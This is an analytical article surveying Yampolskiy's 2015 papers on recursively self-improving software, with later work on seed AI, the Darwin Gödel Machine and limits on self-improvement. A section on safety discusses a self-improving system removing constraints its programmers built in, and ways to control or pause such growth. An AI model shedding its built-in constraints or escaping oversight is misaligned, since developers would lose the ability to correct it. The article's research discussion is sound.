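# Yampolskiy on Types and Theoretical Limits of Recursively Self-Improving Software

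## Good's argument, Yudkowsky's seed AI and the 2015 paper

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement that also makes a system better at producing further improvements. A program that tunes its own settings to sort lists faster has improved, but the improvement is recursive only if it also makes the program better at tuning and the program can apply that skill to itself again. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence research. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall notes in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that self-improvement was on the list of topics for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Much of the interest in RSI comes from the possibility that it might lead to machines that surpass human intelligence and keep improving without human help.

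In February 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, posted a survey of the subject, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, to the preprint server arXiv. In it he asks what kinds of self-improving software there are, whether the recursive kind is possible, what would limit it and where it would end up.

Yampolskiy presented the same material again that year as two papers at AGI-15, the 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* contains the classification, and *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* covers the obstacles. Each has a footnote attributing the text to his book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*. The wording is nearly the same across versions, with some additions. In the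 paper on types, he credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete RSI algorithms but keeps the older sentence that no working RSI software is known to exist.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind the 2015 paper is fifty years older. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, wrote the first draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in April 1963 and amended it a year later. Yampolskiy and others date the paper to 1966, but a Virginia Tech record of the reprint gives the copyright year as 1965.

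Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, his name for the resulting runaway growth, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine, he writes, would be the last invention people need ever make. Yampolskiy's quotation ends there, but Good adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

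Good's definition doesn't show that an ultraintelligent machine is possible, but he had reasons for thinking it was. He expected the first one to be a very large artificial neural network that learns by reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He put the odds of success within the twentieth century at better than even. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it. His claim that design is intellectual work is hard to dispute, and the argument is weakest in its last step, from better machines to an explosion.

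Yampolskiy quotes two other authors in support. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off a rapid evolutionary process. The mathematician John von Neumann held that automata below a critical level of complexity build ever poorer automata, but that above it the process can become explosive. Yampolskiy finds it interesting that Good, Minsky and von Neumann all published in the same year, though von Neumann had died in 1957 and his book was posthumous.

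### From better machines to an explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spells out what the new machines would be better than, which Good does not. Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. If people designed that machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

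That gives a rising series, but it doesn't have to rise far. If the first machine scores 1 on an intelligence scale and each machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the fiftieth successor scores about 117. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, every machine still outdoes its designer, as Good's argument requires, but the scores never pass about 1.21.

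In an intermediate case, the gains run 10 percent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, each equal to the first gain divided by the number of the generation. This series has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to reach 2. In general, a series passes every level if its percentage gains add up to an unlimited total, and stays below some ceiling if their total is finite. So diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the one before, do not by themselves rule out endless improvement. Good's conclusion fails if the gains shrink too fast, and he assumes nothing about how fast they shrink.

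Chalmers restates the argument in a way that exposes its missing assumption. He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++, or superintelligence (at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). Good's argument depends on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers makes by mathematical induction, in which one proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. As Yampolskiy summarises it, if a system AI₀ can produce an AI₁ only slightly more capable than itself, repeating the process leads to a superintelligent AIₙ after n generations.

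The repetition rests on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AIs. Under this assumption, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker is also 10 percent better at designing AIs, and the machine it designs is 10 percent more intelligent again. Growth follows the first series above, and intelligence takes 49 generations to rise a hundredfold.

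The induction depends on four conditions. First, some system must make something more intelligent than itself. Second, this step must work at each generation, and its gains must not dwindle away. Third, very different systems must be comparable on a single scale, which Chalmers assumes for simplicity. Fourth, the designers must use the ability they have, and Chalmers allows that disasters, disinclination or active prevention could stop them. The series only has to reach superintelligence, not continue forever, so a ceiling well above that level would not affect the conclusion.

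In his later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence, and the philosopher David Thorstad likewise describes the hypothesis as one of rapidly accelerating growth. Forty-nine generations of ten years each would take almost five centuries, which is so slow that few people would call it an explosion.

None of this shows that the proportionality thesis is true, because induction cannot establish how design ability depends on intelligence. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it. Yampolskiy gives the thesis one sentence, although several obstacles he describes later in the paper are in effect reasons why it might fail. One of these, which comes from Chalmers, is that perhaps no property worth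 amplifying correlates with the ability to design better software.

### Seed AI

Good's machine designs other machines. Good mentions self-improvement only in an aside about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made self-redesign central to the idea. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, he described a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both it and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to do so again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to build new infrastructure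 by nanotechnology. A 1998 message to the Extropians mailing list uses letters to contrast this with human beings: evolution shaping people is "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI is "C" being optimised by "C".

Yampolskiy cites Yudkowsky's online document *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) for the term "seed AI". A message from August 2001 lays out stages for that project. The programmers first work toward general intelligence, while the program modifies itself without using any intelligence. Later, the program uses general intelligence and an understanding of the design to modify itself. Yudkowsky expected the remaining work to look more like teaching than programming once the AI ran on machine code it had written itself.

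Yudkowsky gives the fullest account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter he wrote in 2002 that was published in 2007. He separates the improver, the part of a system or the procedure that proposes changes, from the content it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed essentially the same. Yudkowsky calls this kind of process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, such as a seed AI, changes to the content make the improver itself more intelligent.

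He also explains how one improvement could lead to another. When the AI improves one of its components, it becomes partly responsible for that component's design, alongside its programmers. Any later improvement to the AI, whoever makes it, may then enable the AI to improve the component further. If the AI has reworked only a few small components, these secondary gains will also be small, and a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third. The effect grows as the AI becomes responsible for more of its own design.

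Yudkowsky expected a long stretch in which people do most of the work. At first the AI does no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Next it can improve a few of its own components, which is useful mainly as a measure of progress. It then takes over a significant share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. Later it makes roughly the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but they are better at making them.

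This changes Good's argument in two ways. First, the system works on its own design, so a gain in ability can directly improve the next round of design. Second, the process can begin at a much lower level of ability. Good's explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at everything, whereas a seed AI can start while it is still much less capable than its programmers, by working on small parts of itself with clear performance measures that they provide.

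Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because the loop yields nothing until there is some intelligence to put into it. In a February 2002 message, he guessed that 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into self-improvement and 10 percent into making the AI "Friendly", his word for safe and benevolent towards people.

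The gap in Good's argument also remains. Gains could shrink with each round of self-improvement within a single system, so one round might not make the next possible. Yudkowsky recognized this problem. He wrote that nobody could infer from the growth of human culture that a seed AI would improve exponentially, or that it would improve no faster than exponentially. He later wrote a technical report on the returns on such improvement. The chapter is an early statement, and by 2006 he was saying that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote it.

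### What Yampolskiy adds

When Yampolskiy took up the subject, it had enthusiasts but a poor record. According to Hall, attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and the belief that it could be done had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The literature lacked an agreed account of what would count as success and a list of reasons to expect failure. Yampolskiy offers both, along with a guess about the outcome.

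Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement (RSI). If most of the source code may change from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, so he suggests defining an RSI system as one that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. Under that definition, it makes little difference whether a machine builds a successor, as in Good's argument, or rewrites itself, like Yudkowsky's seed AI.

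Yampolskiy draws his obstacles to RSI from physics, the theory of computation, logic, and the difficulty any system may have in understanding itself. Some would make RSI impossible, while others would only cap it or slow it down, and he mostly lists them without ranking them.

Yampolskiy guesses that all RSI systems aiming at superintelligence will converge on the same software architecture, whatever seed AI they start from. This architecture would be a practical relative of AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes purely rational decisions but needs unlimited computing power, so no real computer can run it. He puts the idea under the heading "RSI Convergence Theorem", but "conjecture" is a better word because he gives no proof and calls it an intuition.

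Yampolskiy takes no side on whether recursively self-improving software is possible. He writes that its "mere possibility" remains unproven, and that the field's fundamental open problem is whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one. He expects the debate to continue until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or demonstrates such software.

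## Self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

### What counts as an improvement

Yampolskiy starts with improvements that are easy to measure. A new version of a program can solve the same problems faster or with less memory, make fewer errors, or find answers closer to the best possible one. Some efficiency gains speed a program up by a fixed factor, while others slow the growth of its running time as the problem gets bigger.

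Sorting shows the difference between speeding up a method and switching to a better one. A simple method takes about n² steps to sort n items, and a better one takes about n log₂ n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against about 20 million, or roughly 17 minutes against a fiftieth of a second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Doubling the speed of the simple method halves the time for a list of any length. Switching to the better method cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 50,000 for a million items and about 430,000 for ten million. Yampolskiy points out that fixed factors can still matter in practice. If each step of the better method took a thousand times as long, the simple method would be faster for lists shorter than about 14,000 items.

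Yampolskiy describes the smaller kind of gain as a move within a complexity class such as NP, and the larger kind as a move between classes, such as P and NP. But P and NP classify problems, not algorithms. Roughly, P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check that quickly. Sorting is in P whichever method a program uses, so replacing an n² method with an n log n one doesn't change the class, even though it is the larger kind of gain he has in mind. He needs to distinguish changes in constant factors from changes in growth rates.

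For a general-purpose system, it may not be clear which version is better. Suppose the old version scores 60 at chess and 60 at poker, and the new one scores 80 and 40. The new version is better overall only if chess counts for more than half of the total, and the scores don't determine how much each game should count. Yampolskiy overstates this when he concludes that no change is strictly an improvement because a gain in one area always brings a loss in another. A program that plays both games exactly as before, but in half the time, has improved without losing anything.

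Yampolskiy's own measure for general systems is intelligence, which he suggests approximating with IQ tests adapted for machines. Averaging scores over many tests produces a ranking, but the test designers choose the weights. He also regards testing for intelligence above a system's own level as an unsolved problem for that system.

### Three levels of self-change

The lowest of Yampolskiy's three levels is self-modification, in which a program changes its own code, whether or not it improves. The upper two are weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays the same, and RSI, in which the improver also gets better, as in Yudkowsky's account. Yampolskiy notes that the levels are nested, since every recursive improvement is an improvement and every improvement is a modification. He then treats them as separate classes, so "self-modification" in his papers usually means change without improvement.

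Some computer viruses are at that lowest level. Antivirus software looks for known stretches of code, so these viruses rewrite their code from copy to copy while continuing to do the same thing. The rewriting rules stay the same, and later copies are no better disguised than the first. This is true even if hiding counts as part of a virus's task and a disguised copy does that task better than an undisguised one.

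A genetic algorithm is a case of weak self-improvement. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as antenna designs, and scores each one with a formula called a fitness function. It then fills the next generation with altered and recombined copies of the best candidates. The candidates improve while the rules for altering, combining and scoring them stay fixed. Yampolskiy expects the gains to become rarer and smaller once the program has found the easy ones. The example fits his nested levels only loosely, because many genetic algorithms change stored numbers, not their own code.

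An optimising compiler is a harder case because it can work on itself, but that is not enough for RSI. In Yampolskiy's illustrative example, the first application makes the compiler perhaps 20 percent more efficient, the second 3 percent, and later ones nothing. The gains run out because the compiler has a fixed set of optimisations. The first pass applies them to the compiler's own code, the second uses a few openings that the first created, and soon none are left. The resulting compiler runs faster but makes the same changes to any given program as the original did.

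Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement because, although it may improve a system's performance, it doesn't make the system better at improving itself. To qualify, he writes, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. The distinction is less clear for a system that improves itself by trial and error, because more hardware lets it test more changes per day and so improve faster. To find out whether its method of improvement has become better, one has to hold its resources constant.

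### Two problems with the definition of RSI

In the arXiv version of his paper, Yampolskiy adds that a true RSI system is "theorized not to be subject to diminishing returns" and that its improvements would become more substantial with time. The AGI-15 version omits this. It is a disputed prediction, so it does not belong in a definition. A system can get better at improving itself while its gains shrink, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. If it becomes twice as effective each round but the next improvement is three times as hard, each gain will be two thirds of the last.

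The addition also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Yampolskiy classifies RSI systems by how many improvements they can make: a single fundamental one in the most trivial case, many in the hoped-for case, and perhaps an unlimited number. A system that stops after one improvement can hardly be free of diminishing returns. The definition would be better without the prediction, because it would then leave open how large later gains will be.

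The AGI-15 paper on types has a different problem, since it credits Schmidhuber with concrete RSI algorithms yet calls RSI purely theoretical. These claims would be compatible if no one had made the algorithms work, but Yampolskiy describes working examples. In his 1987 diploma thesis, Schmidhuber applied genetic programming, the evolution of programs, to itself to evolve better methods of genetic programming. Yampolskiy writes that a later system of self-modifying programs could already solve complex tasks. In 2001, Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter built a neural network that learned an excellent learning algorithm, at least for quadratic functions.

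Both statements can be true only if "RSI" has two meanings. These systems could change how they learned, and some did so usefully in a narrow domain. None repeatedly replaced its whole approach with a fundamentally better one, which is what Yampolskiy means by RSI when he calls it theoretical. Much of the current disagreement over whether RSI exists also comes from these two meanings.

### How systems find improvements, and who makes them

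Yampolskiy distinguishes two ways of finding improvements. One is exhaustive search with proof, in which a system considers every possible program up to some size and selects one it can prove is an improvement. This is guaranteed to find a better program if a provably better one exists within the size limit, but it is far too slow to be practical. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and checking a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years.

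Yampolskiy lists Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a variant of this approach. The machine contains a program that searches for proofs about the machine's own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine rewrites itself once the search has proved that a rewrite increases expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, so it can also improve how it improves itself. The proofs are difficult to find, and Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, makes it harder to verify a successor.

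The other way is engineering and testing. A system with some scientific competence designs a replacement for itself, tests it and keeps it if it does better. This is feasible, but it gives up the guarantee, since a replacement that passes the tests may fail elsewhere.

Yampolskiy also separates direct from indirect RSI. In direct RSI the system makes all the changes to itself, while in indirect RSI people or other AI systems share the work. He describes computer scientists using ever better software tools to build ever better AI as a limited version of indirect RSI, but adds that one "can't really talk about self-improvement" there because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. That seems too strict. If the tools do part of the design work, the scientists and their tools together form the system that improves AI, and better tools make that system more capable.

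Several of the paper's questions about RSI concern safety. One is whether some code, such as the part that encodes the goals or checks new versions, must stay fixed from one generation to the next. Yampolskiy compares such code to stretches of DNA that many related species share. Fixed code might help preserve a system's goals, but he thinks a system growing more rational is likely to remove constraints its programmers built in. A proof of safety applies only to the code it was written for, so someone would have to prove safety again after every change. He suspects this is easier for a small change than for a completely new program. He also asks whether RSI can happen in an isolated system, or whether it needs the internet, people or other AIs. If it does need them, controlling access to them could be a way to control its speed.

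Finally, he asks whether people could pause the process, ideally by programming a seed AI to improve up to a certain level of intelligence and then wait for instructions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a similar pause that would depend on developers rather than on code inside the system. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. The companies would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

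### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Engineering and testing became much more practical once language models could write software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with experiments because they held that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For instance, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

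Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and organises its work. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

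After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks it was tested on from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20.0 percent for the original. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system's changes included finer-grained editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, without having seen that benchmark. It kept its advantage when the researchers swapped in a different language model.

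Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system could guarantee that it never gets worse, even temporarily, and suspects that this may be impossible. Such a guarantee would have been harmful in the SWE-bench run. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but later versions built on them and scored higher than all their predecessors.

The language model stayed frozen, and the system could not change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents. The agents could change their own tools and ways of working, including the code they used to make further changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that codes better should also modify itself better, because modifying the agent is itself a coding task. They call this a key assumption, and to support it they ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains tapered off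 quickly, while the full system kept improving.

The system shows at least weak self-improvement. Whether it also qualifies as RSI depends on that assumption. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply Yampolskiy's three levels to current systems. They place virtually all of them at the middle level, self-improvement, and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the highest, RSI.

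### Testing whether the improver got better

Such judgements would be easier with an agreed test for RSI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe one, which they call a swap test, in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, and count how often researchers use it. In this test, an earlier and a later version of the improver are each applied to the same starting system with the same budget. If the later version produces a better successor, as judged on tasks not used in the process, the improver itself has got better.

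An ordinary record of rising scores cannot show this, because the system and its improver change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two starting systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, because B is easier to improve. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one appears far better although the two are equally good. The opposite mistake can also happen, because a system's gains shrink as it approaches the highest possible score, even if its improver is getting better.

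The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment does not settle the matter either. It compared a full run with a changing improver to a full run with a fixed one, and the improvers soon had different agents to work on. Chen and colleagues accept the result as evidence that letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not that a later improver beats an earlier one from the same starting point. A swap test would check this by having the original agent and the best evolved agent improve the same code and comparing the results.

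The test classifies the earlier cases sensibly. The self-applied compiler fails because the original and its optimised version make the same changes to any program. Buying more memory doesn't help a system pass, because both improvers must work with the same resources. Diminishing returns no longer affect the classification, because the test compares two improvers from the same starting point rather than early gains with late ones. Yampolskiy's prediction that the improvements will grow becomes a separate claim, and supporting it would take a series of swap tests with widening differences.

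Few researchers have run the test. Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 90 studies that describe their own systems in those terms. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver. 23 of them report some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets.

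Three of the four studies found that the later improver was better. In one of them, on a system called MetaRSI, researchers made two copies of the same starting system. The updated improver raised one copy's score by 7.2 points, while the original improver raised the other's by 4.9. In the fourth study, on a system called STOP, the self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. Another system, AIDE², had no clear advantage over an improver designed by people (the two finished at 0.780 and 0.782), and its developers called the result inconclusive.

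These counts cover only what researchers reported, so they do not show that the other 22 improvers failed to get better. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase. Deciding whether a comparison is fair takes judgement, and two sets of codings agreed on the comparison's design in 81 percent of cases. Still, the three positive results suggest that RSI in the modest sense, a measurably better improver within a limited domain, already exists. They cover a few steps of improvement at most and are little evidence of whether the process can continue.

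### Direct and indirect RSI in practice

The most consequential self-improvement may be happening inside AI companies, where people and AI systems work together. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work in August, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

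By Yampolskiy's definition, this process is at most indirect RSI. It would still be indirect if the system made 99 percent of the changes, because direct RSI requires the system to make all of them. Dividing RSI into only direct and indirect therefore misses most of what is happening. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, offer a finer scale based on who checks the improvements. At the first level, people review every change. At the second, they only audit the results of an automatic check and decide what to deploy. At the third, they play no part. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey belong at the second level.

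A system can be autonomous in making changes but not in checking them, or the reverse. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents wrote every change to their own code, which looks like direct RSI, but people had chosen the benchmarks used to judge whether a change was an improvement. At Anthropic, people still take part in both making and checking changes.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines RSI more narrowly than Yampolskiy does, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that "We are not there yet." This definition is close to Yampolskiy's direct RSI. Someone who also counts indirect RSI could accept every fact in the document and still conclude that RSI has begun, provided that each new model makes Anthropic better at developing the next.

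The 26 percent figure cannot show that this condition is met, since Claude's share of the work could rise because it has become a better researcher or because employees have handed over more of the routine tasks. Evidence about the pace of progress is more direct. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put that pace at about twice its earlier rate, with most of the increase likely due to AI.

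## Whether a program can write a more capable program

Good's argument and Yudkowsky's seed AI both depend on a system producing a more capable one. If no system can do that, it does not matter how quickly later gains would shrink. Yampolskiy collects several arguments, some his own and some from other writers, that this step is impossible or severely limited.

### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy's shortest argument starts with a program R₁ that cannot solve some problem X. If R₁ rewrote its own code and the new version solved X, the rewriting could count as part of solving X. R₁ could then solve X, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that R₁ cannot produce any modification that would let it solve X. The programmer Matt Mahoney had argued informally in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would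 already be that intelligent.

The proof uses "cannot solve X" in two senses. If it means that the present version of R₁ fails to solve X, say within an hour, then a later version can succeed without contradiction. If it means that R₁ never solves X by any route, including rewriting itself, then the assumption already contains the conclusion. To apply the proof to a real program, someone would first have to show that no series of rewrites leads to a solution, which is the question at issue.

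The same reasoning would rule out learning. A program that learns Go by playing against itself plays badly after one game but may beat professionals after enough games. If the training counts as part of the solution, the untrained program could already beat professionals. A comment on the web post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes this point with AlphaZero, which learns the same way. Its source code after one game and after 10²⁰ games is the same except for the few characters that set the number of games, but only the second version can play well without further training. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* compares the idea that a maker must be as capable as its product to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

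The proof is partly right. Given unlimited time, R₁ will solve everything that its successors solve, by building them. Rewriting therefore does not add to the problems that a closed system eventually solves, but it can make the system faster. If R₁ needs a year for each problem and spends a month building a successor that needs a second, the first answer takes a month and every later one takes a second.

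Mahoney's words "or test" raise a harder question, because a system that cannot recognise a better version cannot choose it. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A program can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, ask a rival for the factors, and check the reply with one multiplication, although finding them might take the rival years. Mahoney describes a contest of this kind between a program and an altered copy of itself in a reply in the same discussion. He thought it would fail because the copies would be less intelligent than their parent on average, and the contest would not detect intelligence well enough to compensate.

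Whether he is right depends on how often a copy is better than its parent and how accurately the contest picks the better program. Suppose 1 copy in 100 is better. If the contest is right 90 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of the winning copies are actually better. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, about 91 percent are. Longer contests can be more accurate, so the objection concerns how much testing is needed and does not rule out improvement.

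*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) formally defines one class of RSI systems and shows that computable, efficient ones exist in a restricted version. In simulations, their running time grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number would only double the time. If such systems exist even in a restricted setting, a general proof of impossibility cannot be right.

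Yampolskiy adds that an existing solution may be less useful than it seems for solving a slightly changed problem. Suppose a courier knows the shortest route through 50 towns and then has to visit one more. In the worst case, finding the new shortest route is still in the same class of difficulty as finding it from scratch. But this result concerns finding the best possible answer, while a self-improving system only has to find a better program than its current one.

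### Mahoney's bound on information

Mahoney also makes a more careful argument based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A string of a million ones is long but has low complexity, because a program only has to store the number and an instruction to print that many ones. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990), the program for n ones needs about log n bits. A million random digits usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the shortest encoding of the digits themselves.

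In a 2010 paper that Yampolskiy summarises, Mahoney defines a goal as a function that scores every possible output. A program receives a time limit and outputs a number, which counts as 0 if the program doesn't finish. It has the goal if more time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. Program Q improves on program P if both have the goal and Q scores higher under some time limit, with a further condition on longer limits. An improving sequence is an endless series of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, ..., each improving on the one before. Mahoney calls P₁ recursively self-improving if every program in such a series writes the next one when given the special input −1.

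Very simple programs meet this definition. For example, suppose the score is the output itself and program k outputs k times the time limit. Given the input −1, program k writes a copy of itself with k replaced by k + 1. Each program outscores the one before it, as long as it has time to finish. But the routine for writing successors never changes, so this is only weak self-improvement. In a message of 14 September 2008, Mahoney called a self-improving program he had written "rather trivial".

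The bound on complexity follows from the way each program produces the next. To reproduce the nth program, one needs only the first program, the number n and a short loop that runs the current program on −1, replaces it with the output, and repeats this n − 1 times. Writing K for algorithmic complexity and c for the length of the loop,

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c,

plus a few bits to mark where the number n ends. For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is about 20. Apart from the overhead, a million rewrites can therefore add only about 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

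He also cites Mahoney's simpler claim, which is not quite true, that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc gave the counterexample of a machine that copies itself but adds 1 to a model number in its memory. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some machine in the series must produce one more complex than itself. The only new information is the model number, so the increase is tiny, which agrees with the bound.

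The bound on algorithmic complexity is correct, but it limits how much information a program's output can contain, not how capable that output can be. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of their competition. However intricate the winner is, its algorithmic complexity is no greater than the program's, because running the program reproduces it. A few million random changes to a program would sharply raise its complexity without making it more capable.

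A better program can even be simpler. Another comment on the *contra anton* post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, so it needs less data and can be more accurate. Algorithmic complexity also doesn't measure running time. The theorems of arithmetic add almost no information to the axioms, but a system that has already proved many useful theorems can quickly do things that would take years starting from the axioms alone.

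The bound limits some abilities. A closed system cannot work out facts that don't follow from what it started with, such as how a coin landed in another room, though a system with a camera can look at the coin. A closed system also cannot learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity unless it is highly complex itself, but few tasks require that.

Mahoney deliberately restricted his idea of RSI to closed systems. In a message of 16 September 2008, he excluded any use of information that was not available at the start, which ruled out machine learning, human education and evolution. The bound no longer applies once a system takes in new data. One megabyte of test results can add as many as 8 million bits, compared with about 20 bits from a million rewrites in isolation.

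### Models trained on their own output

Language models can produce training data for their successors, which makes a different kind of closed loop possible. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse a successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output. If it has unlimited output to learn from and learns perfectly, it becomes identical to its predecessor. Training penalises every difference between the two, even one that would make the successor more accurate about the world.

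A successor drifts when it learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's outputs. In a simple case, each generation draws N outputs from the last one and adopts their frequencies as its own. Zenil and colleagues use a measure of diversity equal to the probability that two random outputs differ, and show that each generation loses on average 1/N of what remains. With 1,000 outputs per generation, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Rare outputs disappear permanently when a sample misses them. Real training is more complicated, and keeping older data can prevent the loss.

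The main problem is that nothing in such a loop favours a better model over a merely different one. An outside check can favour the better one. A Go program can generate all its own games because the rules, which it cannot change, determine who won. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a timer can show whether a rewritten program runs faster.

Outside data also helps, even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Suppose each generation trains on a mix of outside data and the previous model's output. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error keeps falling. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains forever. Zenil and colleagues use this calculation to correct a stronger claim, that the outside share must stay above a fixed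 minimum.

The rest of their title states that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", their term for building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or rules. A neural network that does this also qualifies. They consider Fable and Astra, two recent systems from leading AI developers, limited but better candidates than pure language models. Their argument therefore applies much more to closed training loops than to systems that can run code and experiments.

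### Whether a program can understand itself

Yampolskiy also suggests that the least complex system capable of recursive self-improvement may still be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. A system that at first understood all its own code might lose that ability as it improved. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

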